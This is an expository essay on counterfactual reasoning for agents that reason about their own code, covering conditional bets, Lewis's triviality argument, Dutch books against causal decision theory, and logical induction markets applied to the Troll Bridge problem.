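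We can't suppose that a provable statement x is false by changing x alone, because "not not-x" would still be provable and x would follow from it. The proposal instead takes a minimal set of statements that every path from "true" to some conclusion must pass through. It removes the inferences that lead to these statements from anything provable without them, then declares each statement in the set true or false. If the altered statements lead to the conclusion and not to a contradiction, the conclusion counts as their counterfactual consequence.

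This resembles what causal decision theory does with a graph of causes, and it keeps the agent from using the old proofs to refute its own supposition. But the agent starts with a single statement, such as "I take the ten", and needs to know which set to alter and how. The author could not say how to work this out from the statement, and left the construction unfinished.

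## Conditional bets, and the argument that counterfactuals must match them

The proposals for impossible suppositions were meant to settle when a counterfactual is true. Another approach is to ask what an agent should pay for a bet on one. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probabilities as betting prices, defined a kind of bet for conditionals. The buyer pays p for a bet on o conditional on a. If a and o both happen, the bet pays $1. If a happens but o doesn't, it pays nothing. If a doesn't happen, the seller calls off the bet and refunds p.

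Conditional bets look promising for an agent choosing an action. A bet on the material conditional a → o pays out whenever the agent doesn't take a, but a conditional bet earns its buyer nothing in that case.

### How to build a conditional bet

Suppose a share of a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the agent will buy or sell shares of any statement at a price equal to its probability. A conditional bet then pays the same as one share of "a and o" plus p shares of "not a".

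| What happens | One share of "a and o" | p shares of "not a" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and o | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and not-o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not a | 0 | p | p |

The shares cost P(a and o) + p · P(not a). Since they pay the same as the conditional bet in every case, they should also cost the same:

p = P(a and o) + p · (1 − P(a))

p · P(a) = P(a and o)

p = P(a and o) / P(a)

The fair price of the conditional bet is therefore the conditional probability P(o | a).

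For example, let P(a) be 0.4 and P(a and o) be 0.3. The conditional bet costs 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The share of "a and o" costs 0.30 and the 0.75 shares of "not a" cost 0.45, for the same total of 0.75.

If the agent sets any other price, a trader can guarantee a profit at its expense. Suppose the agent sells the conditional bet for 0.60 and keeps its other prices. A trader buys the bet, then sells the agent one share of "a and o" for 0.30 and 0.6 shares of "not a" for 0.36. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the trader keeps 0.06. A set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss is a Dutch book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. The trader's profit equals the pricing error, 0.15, times P(a), so the same error costs the agent less when a is less likely.

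Doty's *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a general connection of this kind for markets that allow bets on any combination of statements with "and", "or" and "not". Proving that a trading strategy always makes a profit is the same as proving an inequality that holds for every probability function. Doty also shows that this is equivalent to the known computational problem of finding how many statements on a list can be true together. That problem is hard enough that nobody should expect to check a large set of prices by hand.

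Doty counts a state of affairs as possible only if every theorem of the background logic is true in it. A price that once looked reasonable can therefore become unsafe after a new proof. For instance, if the logic proves a → not-o, then "a and o" is true in no possible state, and an agent that still pays 0.30 for a share of "a and o" gives the seller a sure profit.

### What a proof does to the two prices

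A share of a → o pays $1 unless a happens without o. With the same numbers, P(a and not-o) is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the share costs $0.90, while the conditional bet costs $0.75.

Now suppose PA proves a → not-o, and the agent's probability of taking a initially stays at 0.4. The price of the conditional bet falls to 0. But a → o is still true whenever the agent doesn't take a, so a share of it costs 0.60. This price rises as the agent grows surer that it won't take a.

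| | Before the proof | After the proof, P(a) = 0.4 | After the proof, P(a) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on o conditional on a | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of a → o | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Share of a → not-o | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the agent would pay 99 cents for "if I do a, o happens" and a dollar for "if I do a, o doesn't happen".

The price of a material conditional a → o is 1 − P(a) · (1 − P(o | a)), which is high if a makes o likely or if a is itself unlikely. Suppose an agent that wants to arrive safely takes a mountain road with probability 0.05 and a valley road with probability 0.95. It would arrive safely 20% of the time by the mountain road and 90% of the time by the valley road. A share of "mountain → safe" then costs 0.96, and a share of "valley → safe" costs about 0.91. An agent that followed these prices would choose the mountain road because it had been unlikely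 to choose it, so a market in material conditionals can't guide a choice. The conditional prices, 0.20 and 0.90, rank the roads correctly.

At Troll Bridge, however, the conditional price causes the trouble. Because of the Löbian proof, a bet that crossing yields 10, conditional on crossing, costs 0. (Later sections cover how proofs move prices in a running market, and whether selling the bet as one inseparable contract would help.)

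### Is the price the probability of anything?

It would be convenient if the conditional bet were a bet on some sentence, "if a, then o", whose probability was always P(o | a). Robert Stalnaker proposed that the ordinary "if" works this way, which philosophers call Stalnaker's thesis. The thesis has psychological support. *Probability Logic, Inferentialism, and Rationality* (Over, Gilio and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people, when asked how strongly they believe a conditional, answer with the conditional probability. The match fails for conditionals with unrelated parts, such as "If Napoleon is dead, Oxford is in England".

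David Lewis proved in 1976 that no sentence can have a probability that always equals the conditional probability of o given a, and he extended the result in *Probabilities of Conditionals II* (1986). In a short version of the argument, a ⇒ o stands for the supposed sentence, and we assume that a could happen with or without o.

1. By the thesis, P(a ⇒ o) = P(o | a).
2. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(a ⇒ o) = P(a ⇒ o | o) · P(o) + P(a ⇒ o | not-o) · P(not-o).
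3. The thesis should still hold after the agent learns o. Once it has learned o, it is certain of o whether or not a happens, so P(a ⇒ o | o) = 1.
4. By the same reasoning, P(a ⇒ o | not-o) = 0.
5. So P(o | a) = P(o).

In our example, P(o | a) is 0.75. If P(o) is 0.5, the argument leads to the contradiction that 0.75 equals 0.5. The thesis can hold in general only in trivial cases, where no statement is evidence about any other.

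Lines 3 and 4 assume that "if" means the same thing before and after the agent learns something. *Contextualist Theories of the Indicative Conditional and Stalnaker's Thesis* (2014) points out that Lewis's proof needs this assumption and argues for a limit on theories that drop it. Some later models satisfy the thesis by letting the meaning of "if" vary with the speaker's evidence.

A simpler reason to doubt that such a sentence exists is that a share of a sentence pays either $1 or nothing, while a conditional bet can also pay a refund. The refund depends on the price, so the number of "not a" shares in the bundle has to change whenever the price does.

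One response is to give conditionals a third truth value, "undefined", when the antecedent is false. Schwarz (2026) describes a problem this creates for choice. Someone deciding between the two bills wants to say "if I take the ten I get $10, and if I don't I get $5". One of the two antecedents must be false, so one half of the sentence is undefined and the whole can never be true. If we instead count "X and Y" as true when one part is true and the other undefined, then joining any conditional to a tautology turns it into the material conditional. In our example, adding "and 1 = 1" would raise the probability of "if a, then o" from 0.75 to 0.90.

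Over and colleagues follow de Finetti and treat the conditional "if a, then o" as an uncertain quantity. It has the value 1 if a and o happen, 0 if a happens without o, and P(o | a) if a doesn't happen. They also treat compounds of conditionals as quantities, so they don't have to decide whether an undefined part makes a compound true.

Lewis's argument also applies to the requirement that counterfactuals match conditional probabilities, if C(o | a) is a claim with a truth value and its probability must always equal P(o | a). Abram Demski would like the probability of a counterfactual claim to equal the agent's counterfactual degree of belief, but has admitted that this may not be possible. It is safer to treat the requirement as a rule about degrees of belief and expected utilities.

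### When the agent is certain it won't act

If P(a) = 0, the equation p · P(a) = P(a and o) becomes 0 = 0, which any p satisfies. The seller will always refund the bet, so no trader can exploit the price, whatever it is.

The usual remedy is to take conditional probability as the starting point, as Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi did, instead of defining it as a ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* says that this avoids the problem of missing values. Over and colleagues do the same. In their example, someone picks a positive whole number at random, with every number equally likely. Each number must then have probability 0, and so must "1 or 2". The ratio for "it is 1, given that it is 1 or 2" is 0/0, but the obvious value, 1/2, is coherent with the other probabilities.

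But that value comes from the symmetry between 1 and 2, and an agent that has proved it won't take the ten has no such symmetry to use. It can price "I get $10, given that I take the ten" anywhere from 0 to 1 and still be coherent. Jessica Taylor has defined a version of evidential decision theory that fills in the missing values, but betting alone doesn't determine them. An agent could therefore hold any counterfactual beliefs about an action it has ruled out without exposing itself to a sure loss.

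### Demski's two offers

Demski argues that there is no such freedom for actions the agent might still take. The argument first appeared in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, and Demski revised it in October 2020. It applies to any theory that rates actions by counterfactuals, whether those counterfactuals are based on physical causes or on logic.

Let c be the utility the agent counterfactually expects from action a, and e the utility it expects conditional on a. Suppose c and e differ and P(a) is above 0. A bookie makes the agent two offers.

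1. Before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a bet for 2d. The bet pays nothing unless the agent takes a. If the agent takes a and gets utility U, the bet pays c − U when c is higher than e, and U − c when c is lower.
2. As part of the decision itself, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for d.

Before the decision, the agent bets according to its ordinary probabilities. The bet is worth P(a) times the gap between c and e, so the agent accepts if d is small enough. When it decides, it rates its options by counterfactuals. If it considers taking a, it expects U to equal c, so the bet looks worthless, and if it considers any other action, the bet pays nothing. It therefore prefers to sell the bet whichever action it takes, and ends up d poorer.

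With P(a) = 0.4, c = 10 and e = 6, the bet is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 beforehand. The bookie could sell it for 1 and buy it back for 0.5.

The bookie uses only P(a), c and e, which the agent also knows, and it profits without predicting the action. The agent learns nothing between the two offers. Even if it did, Demski says, an agent that will sell the bet back no matter what it learns should not have bought it.

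The argument requires P(a) to be above 0. If the agent is certain of its choice, the argument covers only the action it will take, and the minimal rule already requires a counterfactual about that action to match what happens. The chicken rule or random exploration would keep the probabilities of the other actions positive. The bookie's profit also shrinks as P(a) falls. Demski suggests that agents with limited computing power, which can't avoid every small loss, might reasonably keep a larger gap between c and e for actions they rarely take.

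One commenter objected that exploration doesn't supply the right kind of probability. Suppose the agent will almost certainly choose b and takes a only when a random process forces it to. When it chooses b, it also sells the bet, which is worthless in that case. The bet has value only when the agent is forced into a, and then the agent doesn't choose whether to sell. Demski grants that this agent doesn't lose money for certain, but replies that causal decision theory is supposed to advise every agent, including this one, and it advises this one to accept a sure loss.

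The same commenter considered an agent that is unsure of its action because it expects to learn something before it acts. The agent's counterfactual expectation may then change between the two offers. If the bet uses the old value of c, the agent may no longer think it worthless and may keep it, but if the bet uses the new value, the agent has no reason to buy it. Demski responds by restricting the claim to actions that still have positive probability immediately before the decision.

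### Two boxes and a seller who predicts

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a more concrete case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. The buyer and seller both think her predictions are right 75% of the time.

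Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability 0.25, so the buyer loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. Under evidential decision theory, the best choice is to buy nothing.

Causal decision theory holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box contains money with probability 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer buys it. Once the buyer knows which box they bought, they agree with the seller that it is probably empty.

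A second version turns this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who uses causal decision theory knows that they will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday, they treat that purchase like any other uncertain event and expect to lose $0.25 on it, so they pay $0.20 to avoid it, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing. The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer, because a third party can make the prediction and fill the boxes.

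Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra offer first because they require the buyer to know all the rules. A simpler scheme would sell the buyer a box and then charge a fee to undo the purchase, but a buyer who expected to undo the purchase might not buy the box at all.

Demski's two offers have this simpler structure, so the same foresight seems to defeat them. An agent that knows it will sell the bet back expects to pay 2d and recover d, so it should refuse the first offer. The bookie profits only if the second offer is a surprise, or if the agent judges each bet as if it were the last. The agent's valuations still conflict even with foresight, since it refuses a bargain because it expects to undervalue the bet later. But refusing a bargain isn't a sure loss, and the case with the cancellation fee is the stronger Dutch book.

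### Can a causal decision theorist escape?

One defense is to be unpredictable, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the boxes and still profit. A bot that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online had won 61% more rounds than it lost after about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program whose code the seller can read is perfectly predictable. Deciding by coin toss would help, but causal decision theory never strictly prefers to do so, and a seller who could see the toss might empty the boxes in response.

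In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends buying a box. He argues that an option must maximize expected utility at the moment of choice, given what the agent then believes. Box 2 looks better as you become sure that you will take box 1, and both boxes look full as you become sure that you will take neither. None of the three choices is stable, so you should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how your indecision will end, you make a profit on average and have no reason to pay the $0.20. If the predictor can foresee it, no stable state exists, and Schwarz thinks that the theory may neither permit nor forbid any option. It would then be sensible to pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid making a foolish purchase on Tuesday.

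This is a good answer for people who can stay undecided, but it helps a program less, because a program must return something and the predictor may have read its code.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case of Gallow's. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the one before it. Suppose you took A. If she expected you to keep it, A contains $0 and B contains $100. If she expected you to swap, A contains −$100 and B contains $0. Either way, B contains $100 more than A, so swapping leaves you $40 better off after the fee, and causal decision theory recommends it. But if the predictor is infallible, you always finish with −$60, while someone who never swaps finishes with $0. Schwarz replies that the set-up favors evidential agents,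 because the predictor puts −$100 in the first box of anyone she expects to swap.

Causal decision theorists could also accept the losses and point out that other theories do badly elsewhere. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory, and says that for almost any two theories, some cases favor one and some favor the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can do best everywhere, since someone could always reward people for following a rival theory. But they object that the buyer loses money voluntarily, despite having a free way out.

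They also concede that evidential agents can change their minds over time. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, such an agent would commit in advance to taking one box, but takes both once it has seen the money. Seeing the money explains that change, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in their own case. Demski adds that evidential agents are consistent over time whenever payoffs depend only on the actions they actually take. A later choice then affects only the situation in which the agent makes it. The earlier self values each option at the later self's expected utility times the probability of reaching that situation, so both selves rank the options the same way.

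Causal decision theory could also be changed so that the buyer chooses a plan for both days at once. "Buy nothing" is a better plan than paying the fee, but in the one-day version the buyer still buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a buyer who holds several sets of probabilities and rates each option by its lowest expected value across them. Each box is probably empty under at least one of the sets, so this buyer refuses both. The same buyer still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is causal decision theory's best-known recommendation.

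*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020), which uses a puzzle about belief after memory loss, suggests that causal decision theory goes wrong by letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice. This diagnosis fits the boxes if the predictor is perfect, because the buyer would still count the $3 from buying a full box even though nobody would ever buy one. The diagnosis also resembles Sandgren and Williamson's proposal to set aside combinations of action and state that would violate the laws, and it has the same drawback for an agent that has ruled out an action by proof.

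### Can the agent stand outside its own decision?

Dutch book arguments normally assume that offering a bet changes nothing else. That is a safe assumption for a bet on the weather, but a bet on your own action may affect what you do. One commenter asked whether Demski's agent should value the bet using the probability of action a after buying it, since this could differ from the probability before. Demski replied that the argument assumes the purchase doesn't affect the later choice, and that the bookie can make this plausible by keeping the stakes tiny. If the bet's payoffs are all divided by a thousand, buying it should change the choice only when two actions are almost tied.

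Diffractor found a case in which the bet does change the choice. The agent in the earlier example always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. A bookie attaches a bet to the right path that pays the agent 0.5 but costs it 12 if a ray has struck. The agent doesn't think going right would cause damage, so it likes the bet. But if the bet makes going right its best option, a healthy agent will go right, so doing so is no longer a sign of damage and the bookie loses its advantage. Diffractor raised this objection to an early version of Demski's argument. The revised version tries to avoid the problem with a bet that looks worthless at the moment of decision, which gives the agent no new reason to prefer any action.

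A more general doubt is whether probabilities, and the betting arguments for them, apply to things the agent controls. Demski noted that people can bet on elections they vote in, and described an imaginary imp on your shoulder that watches you and bets on what you will do without influencing you. The imp should have ordinary probabilities about your actions, which suggests that you should too. The commenter answered that the imp never has to decide anything, so it never receives the second offer. Demski accepted this and conceded that different laws might govern beliefs about our own actions, though nobody in the exchange could say what those laws would be. According to Demski, Scott Garrabrant thinks that probability suits things outside the agent's influence and that the consequences of actions need another concept.

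This doubt is strongest for an agent that reasons about its own code, because everything it bets on may depend on the computation that sets its prices. The doubt matters less for Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, because whether to pay the cancellation fee is an ordinary decision that the buyer faces on Monday. The buyer loses $0.20 even if we never ask what they would pay for a bet on themselves.

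If counterfactual expectations must match conditional ones, the agent at Troll Bridge seems unable to justify crossing. Its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, and a higher counterfactual expectation would let a bookie guarantee it a loss. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts this Dutch book argument but still holds that the agent is wrong to refuse to cross. It proposes that the two expectations should agree in situations the agent actually faces, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other.

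## Logical induction: a market that prices mathematical claims

In the betting arguments, the agent's prices were given. An agent that reasons about its own code needs a way to set prices, even for claims it has not yet proved or refuted, and ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one. Suppose φ is a true statement about the 87,653rd digit of π. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so the laws of probability require the agent to be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated any digits of π.

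*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a stock market for mathematical statements. It requires only that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profit at limited risk. A market that meets this requirement is called a logical inductor, and the paper gives an algorithm for one. Its prices cover every statement in the language, including statements about what the agent will do and what it will get, so the agent could use them to choose its actions.

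### Proofs, worlds and traders

Each day, anyone can buy or sell shares of a statement at that day's market price. A share pays $1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

It might seem simplest to pay shareholders when a proof appears. But PA neither proves nor refutes some statements, and as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out, such a market would only price whether a statement is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in "worlds". A world labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". On day n, a world is still plausible if it makes everything on the list true. Many plausible worlds contradict PA in ways that the list has not yet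 revealed. (They drop out once it does, unlike the impossible worlds that Diffractor's valuations were meant to describe.)

Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but proves neither X nor Y on its own. A trader buys ten shares of X at $0.20 and ten shares of Y at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once "X or Y" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead.

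A trader is a program that each day produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the day number, and its rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices changes the order only slightly. A trader doesn't need to understand the statements. It could, for example, buy whichever of X and not-not-X is cheaper and sell the other.

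A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed level in any plausible world, but has no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. Its losses can never exceed the cost of the shares it bought before the proof. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

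### Prices at which the orders balance

The day's prices depend on the traders' orders, which depend on the day's prices. If the orders don't vary continuously with the prices, there may be no prices at which they balance. Let χ be the statement "today's price of χ is below $0.50". If the price is below $0.50, χ is true and traders want to buy it. If the price is $0.50 or more, χ is false and they want to sell. If they switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50, their orders don't balance at any price. A trader whose orders vary continuously with the price, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must do neither at some price in between.

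Suppose one trader orders 2(0.7 − p) shares at price p and another orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the orders balance.

When traders deal in many statements at once, the existence of such prices follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It says that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. Here the cube has one dimension, running from 0 to 1, for each statement traded that day, so a point in the cube is a complete list of prices. The map adjusts every price by the net number of shares that traders want to buy, and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

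new price = max(0, min(1, old price + net order))

At a fixed point, the net order for a statement can differ from zero only if traders are buying at $1 or selling at $0. Neither trade can make a profit, so the traders as a group gain nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to a fixed point that the group's profit on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The group's total profit is then always less than $1.

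This group has to represent every polynomial-time trader. The algorithm adds one trader each day and gives each trader copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), which keeps the sum finite. If a copy's order would lose more in any plausible world than the copy would have left there, the algorithm shrinks the whole order until the copy can afford it in all of them.

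If some trader could exploit the prices, the weighted group would exploit them too. Since the group's profit stays below $1, no trader can.

### What the criterion guarantees

A market that no such trader can exploit has several useful properties, according to Garrabrant and colleagues.

- The price of every statement converges, and the limits form a coherent probability distribution that gives 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything it refutes.
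- Prices can run ahead of proofs. If a fast program lists a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof won't appear until much later. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these theorems cheaply and waiting for the proofs.
- If PA neither proves nor refutes a statement, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.
- Prices of statements about the market's own prices also become accurate. The price of a paradoxical statement like χ approaches $0.50, so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

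If PA is consistent, it can't settle the statement "PA is consistent", so the price of that statement never converges to 1. But for any computable function f, the price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows. Abram Demski thinks an agent at Troll Bridge should have this attitude, since it allows for a small risk that the logic is inconsistent.

These are guarantees about the long run. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. No computable function gives, for every theorem, the number of days its price will take to get within a given distance of 1 and stay there. The algorithm isn't meant for practical use, because it is far too slow.

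### Conditional prices on unlikely actions

The simplest way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to apply evidential decision theory to its prices. On day n, the agent computes each action's expected utility from that day's conditional prices and takes the action with the highest expected utility, except that it sometimes explores at random.

Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of o given a as the price of "a and o" divided by the price of a, with two adjustments. If a has a price of 0, they set the conditional price to 1. They also cap the ratio at 1, because early prices can be badly inconsistent. For example, if "a and o" costs $0.12 and a costs $0.01, the uncapped ratio is 12.

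"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's prices conditional on a fixed statement form a logical inductor for the axioms plus that statement. But if the axioms refute the statement, no world is consistent with the enlarged theory, so no trader can exploit the prices and the guarantee is empty.

The paper leaves this case open and illustrates it with Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves with an unusual property. After the 1994 proof, one could also answer that 1 would equal 2. The first answer seems better, and there is some reason to expect a logical inductor's prices to match it for a while. Until the list of proofs rules out the worlds where the theorem is false, the prices must allow for those worlds, and they are probably sensible if the proof takes a long time to arrive. But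 the price of the theorem being false eventually goes to 0, and the paper gives no guarantee about prices conditional on it.

An agent has the same problem with any action it stops taking, because nobody can profit by correcting the price of a bet that is sure to be refunded. If the agent sometimes explores at random, some of these bets are settled instead of refunded, but the troll can then punish the exploration.

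In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tries to train the market on counterfactuals directly. Each trader receives a possible action and places its orders assuming the agent takes it. This produces a separate set of prices for each action, and the agent compares the utilities those prices predict. The algorithm then scores the traders only on their orders for the action the agent took.

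Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a natural baseline and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. One reason may be the scoring rule. If the agent always takes the five, a trader loses nothing by predicting that the ten would bring disaster, because nobody ever scores that prediction. Troll Bridge would presumably cause trouble too. In the market for crossing, traders can safely bet that the agent crosses, because their orders count only when it does. If PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, they can bet on the explosion just as safely.

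### How a proof moves a price

A proof affects the market through the budget rule. Suppose only two traders are interested in a statement X. One has $1 and wants to buy as many shares as possible, and the other has $9 and wants to sell as many as possible. We can ignore the weights.

Before there is a proof, X is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. At price p, the buyer loses p per share if X is false, so with a budget of 1 it can afford 1/p shares. The seller loses 1 − p per share if X is true, so with a budget of 9 it can afford to sell 9/(1 − p) shares. These quantities are equal when p is 0.10, the buyer's fraction of the total money, and ten shares change hands.

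Suppose a proof of X appears. X is now true in every plausible world, so the buyer can't lose at any price up to $1, and the budget rule no longer limits its order. If it orders a million shares, the seller, which still loses 1 − p on each share, can supply them only if 9/(1 − p) = 1,000,000, which gives a price of 0.999991. The price has jumped from 0.10 to almost 1, although the seller began with nine times as much money as the buyer.

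The buyer could order far more than a million. Diffractor notes that the largest order a trader can specify grows doubly exponentially with the day number. No opponent with a fixed budget can keep the price of a proved statement down for long.

A forum proposal called *Logical Share Splitting* uses the same incentive to pay people for finding proofs. In that market, anyone who proves that two statements are equivalent can exchange shares in one for shares in the other. A trader who proves X can therefore exchange each share of X for a dollar. If X costs $0.80, a trader with a proof makes 20 cents on every share and should buy all the shares on offer.

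### From "provable" to "believed"

A Löbian argument needs a step showing that if a statement is provable, it is true. In the five-and-ten problem, this step holds because the agent acts on whatever it proves. An agent that acts on market prices has no such rule in its code, but proofs affect those prices, and that effect can replace the rule.

Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as part of exploration. Let X be "if the agent crosses on day n, the bridge blows up".

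1. Suppose that a proof of X is on the list by day n.
2. Traders can then buy X without risk, so its price is very close to 1.
3. The negation of X is "the agent crosses and the bridge holds", so the price of that is very close to 0. Exploration keeps the price of "the agent crosses" well above 0, so the conditional price of a safe crossing is also low.
4. The agent therefore doesn't choose to cross. If it crosses, it is exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
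5. So if X has a proof that appears in time, X is true. By a version of Löb's theorem for bounded reasoners, X then has a proof.

Line 3 requires the price of X to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the agent crosses in 1% of rounds by exploring. If the price of X is 0.999991, the price of a safe crossing is at most 0.000009, and its price conditional on crossing is at most 0.000009/0.01 = 0.0009. But if the price of X is only 0.99, the conditional price of a safe crossing could be as high as 1. The argument therefore works only if traders can buy enormous quantities of X as soon as the proof appears.

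*Troll Bridge* reports that an exploring agent of this kind eventually notices the Löbian proof and refuses to cross, perhaps after many safe crossings. Demski omits the proof for this case because it is more complicated.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had doubted an earlier sketch of this argument, saying that one has to be very careful about Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large". The guarantees for logical inductors hold only from some unspecified day onward, but the Löbian argument has to show, for a particular day, that a proof of X would make X true. Christiano suggested testing the argument by giving 90% of the initial wealth to a trader that tries to get the agent across the bridge, and seeing what happens.

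Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, the wealthy trader clearly can't influence the price once the theorem prover shows that crossing is bad. Demski would be surprised if the result were very different when prices only rise quickly after a proof, but accepted that the slower rise might block the argument and was worth checking.

Diffractor checked it and concluded that both kinds of market probably fail. In the version with jumping prices, the agent probably refuses to cross. The original algorithm seems to allow the same failure because of the loophole in its budget rule. As in the example with $1 and $9, a proof lets a poor trader overwhelm a rich one.

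The loophole may also bring back the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a wealthy trader keeps betting that wolves will maul the agent if it takes the ten. If a proof appears that the ten pays $10 and involves no wolves, a small trader can place a gigantic bet on it, and the agent takes the ten. The wealthy trader therefore can't guarantee that the agent stays on the five forever, though people had used similar reasoning to suggest that different logical inductors could settle on different bills. Proofs about what happens can thus change what happens, which is enough for a Löbian argument. Diffractor strongly suspects that one could make any given logical inductor settle on either bill by choosing the order in which proofs appear.

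### A cap on the number of shares

Diffractor's repair changes the budget rule. The original rule stops an order from losing more than the trader has left in any plausible world. The new rule caps the number of shares in an order at the number of dollars the trader has left in its worst plausible world, even when the trader can't lose.

To see the difference with the same two traders, suppose a proof of X has appeared but the seller is determined to hold the price at 0.10. With $1, the buyer can buy only one share on the first day. That share is certain to be worth $1, so the buyer gains $0.90 at the seller's expense.

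| Day | Buyer's money | Seller's money | Shares bought at 0.10 | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $9.00 | 1.00 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.90 | $8.10 | 1.90 | $1.71 |
| 3 | $3.61 | $6.39 | 3.61 | $3.25 |
| 4 | $6.86 | $3.14 | | |

On the fourth day, the buyer can order more shares than the seller can supply, and the price rises to reflect the proof. For the three days before that, X was provable but the market priced it at 0.10, so line 2 of the Löbian argument fails.

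At Troll Bridge, this gives a rich trader time to keep the agent crossing. In Diffractor's version, the payoffs are 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying, and the troll punishes crossing only when the agent is exploring. The market contains a special trader, the enforcer, which bets on safe crossings.

The enforcer bets on the claims that Garrabrant and colleagues use to define expected utility. For a payoff between 0 and 1, they average the prices of statements of the form "the payoff is above i/n". With n = 4, these are the claims that it is above 0, above 1/4, above 1/2 and above 3/4. The enforcer starts buying a claim when the claim's price conditional on crossing falls below 0.51, and it buys more as the price drops, until it commits all its money at 0.505. Because the bets are conditional on crossing, they neither make nor lose money if the agent stays.

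As long as the enforcer can trade more shares than its opponents, none of these prices can fall below 0.505, and neither can the expected utility of crossing. The enforcer does nothing until the market's estimate for staying has settled within 0.005 of the true value, 0.5. From then on, crossing looks better than staying, so the agent crosses whenever it isn't exploring.

### The contest of bankrolls

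The opponents could still win by becoming richer than the enforcer. Diffractor treats all the other traders as one combined trader and shows that this trader can trade at most about 7 shares at first. This limit rises only if the enforcer loses money.

The opponents lose money on average. They sell the enforcer shares for at most $0.51, and each share pays $1 when the agent crosses safely. Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds and crosses in half of those. In the 98% of rounds when it doesn't explore, it crosses deliberately, and the enforcer gains at least $0.49 a share. In 1% it crosses while exploring, and the enforcer loses at most $0.51 a share. In the other 1% it stays, and the bets are cancelled. The enforcer's average gain is at least 0.98 × 0.49 − 0.01 × 0.51, or about $0.475 a share.

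A run of explosions could still ruin the enforcer, so it needs to start with plenty of money. Suppose it starts with $700, the opponents bet everything they can, and every bet settles at once. Each explosion then raises the opponents' limit by about half, so they would need ten explosions in a row to grow from $7 to more than half of the total. This is extremely unlikely, since only about one crossing in a hundred is exploratory. A larger starting sum makes it even less likely, so Diffractor concludes that a large enough sum can bring the probability of crossing forever, except when exploring, as close to 1 as one likes.

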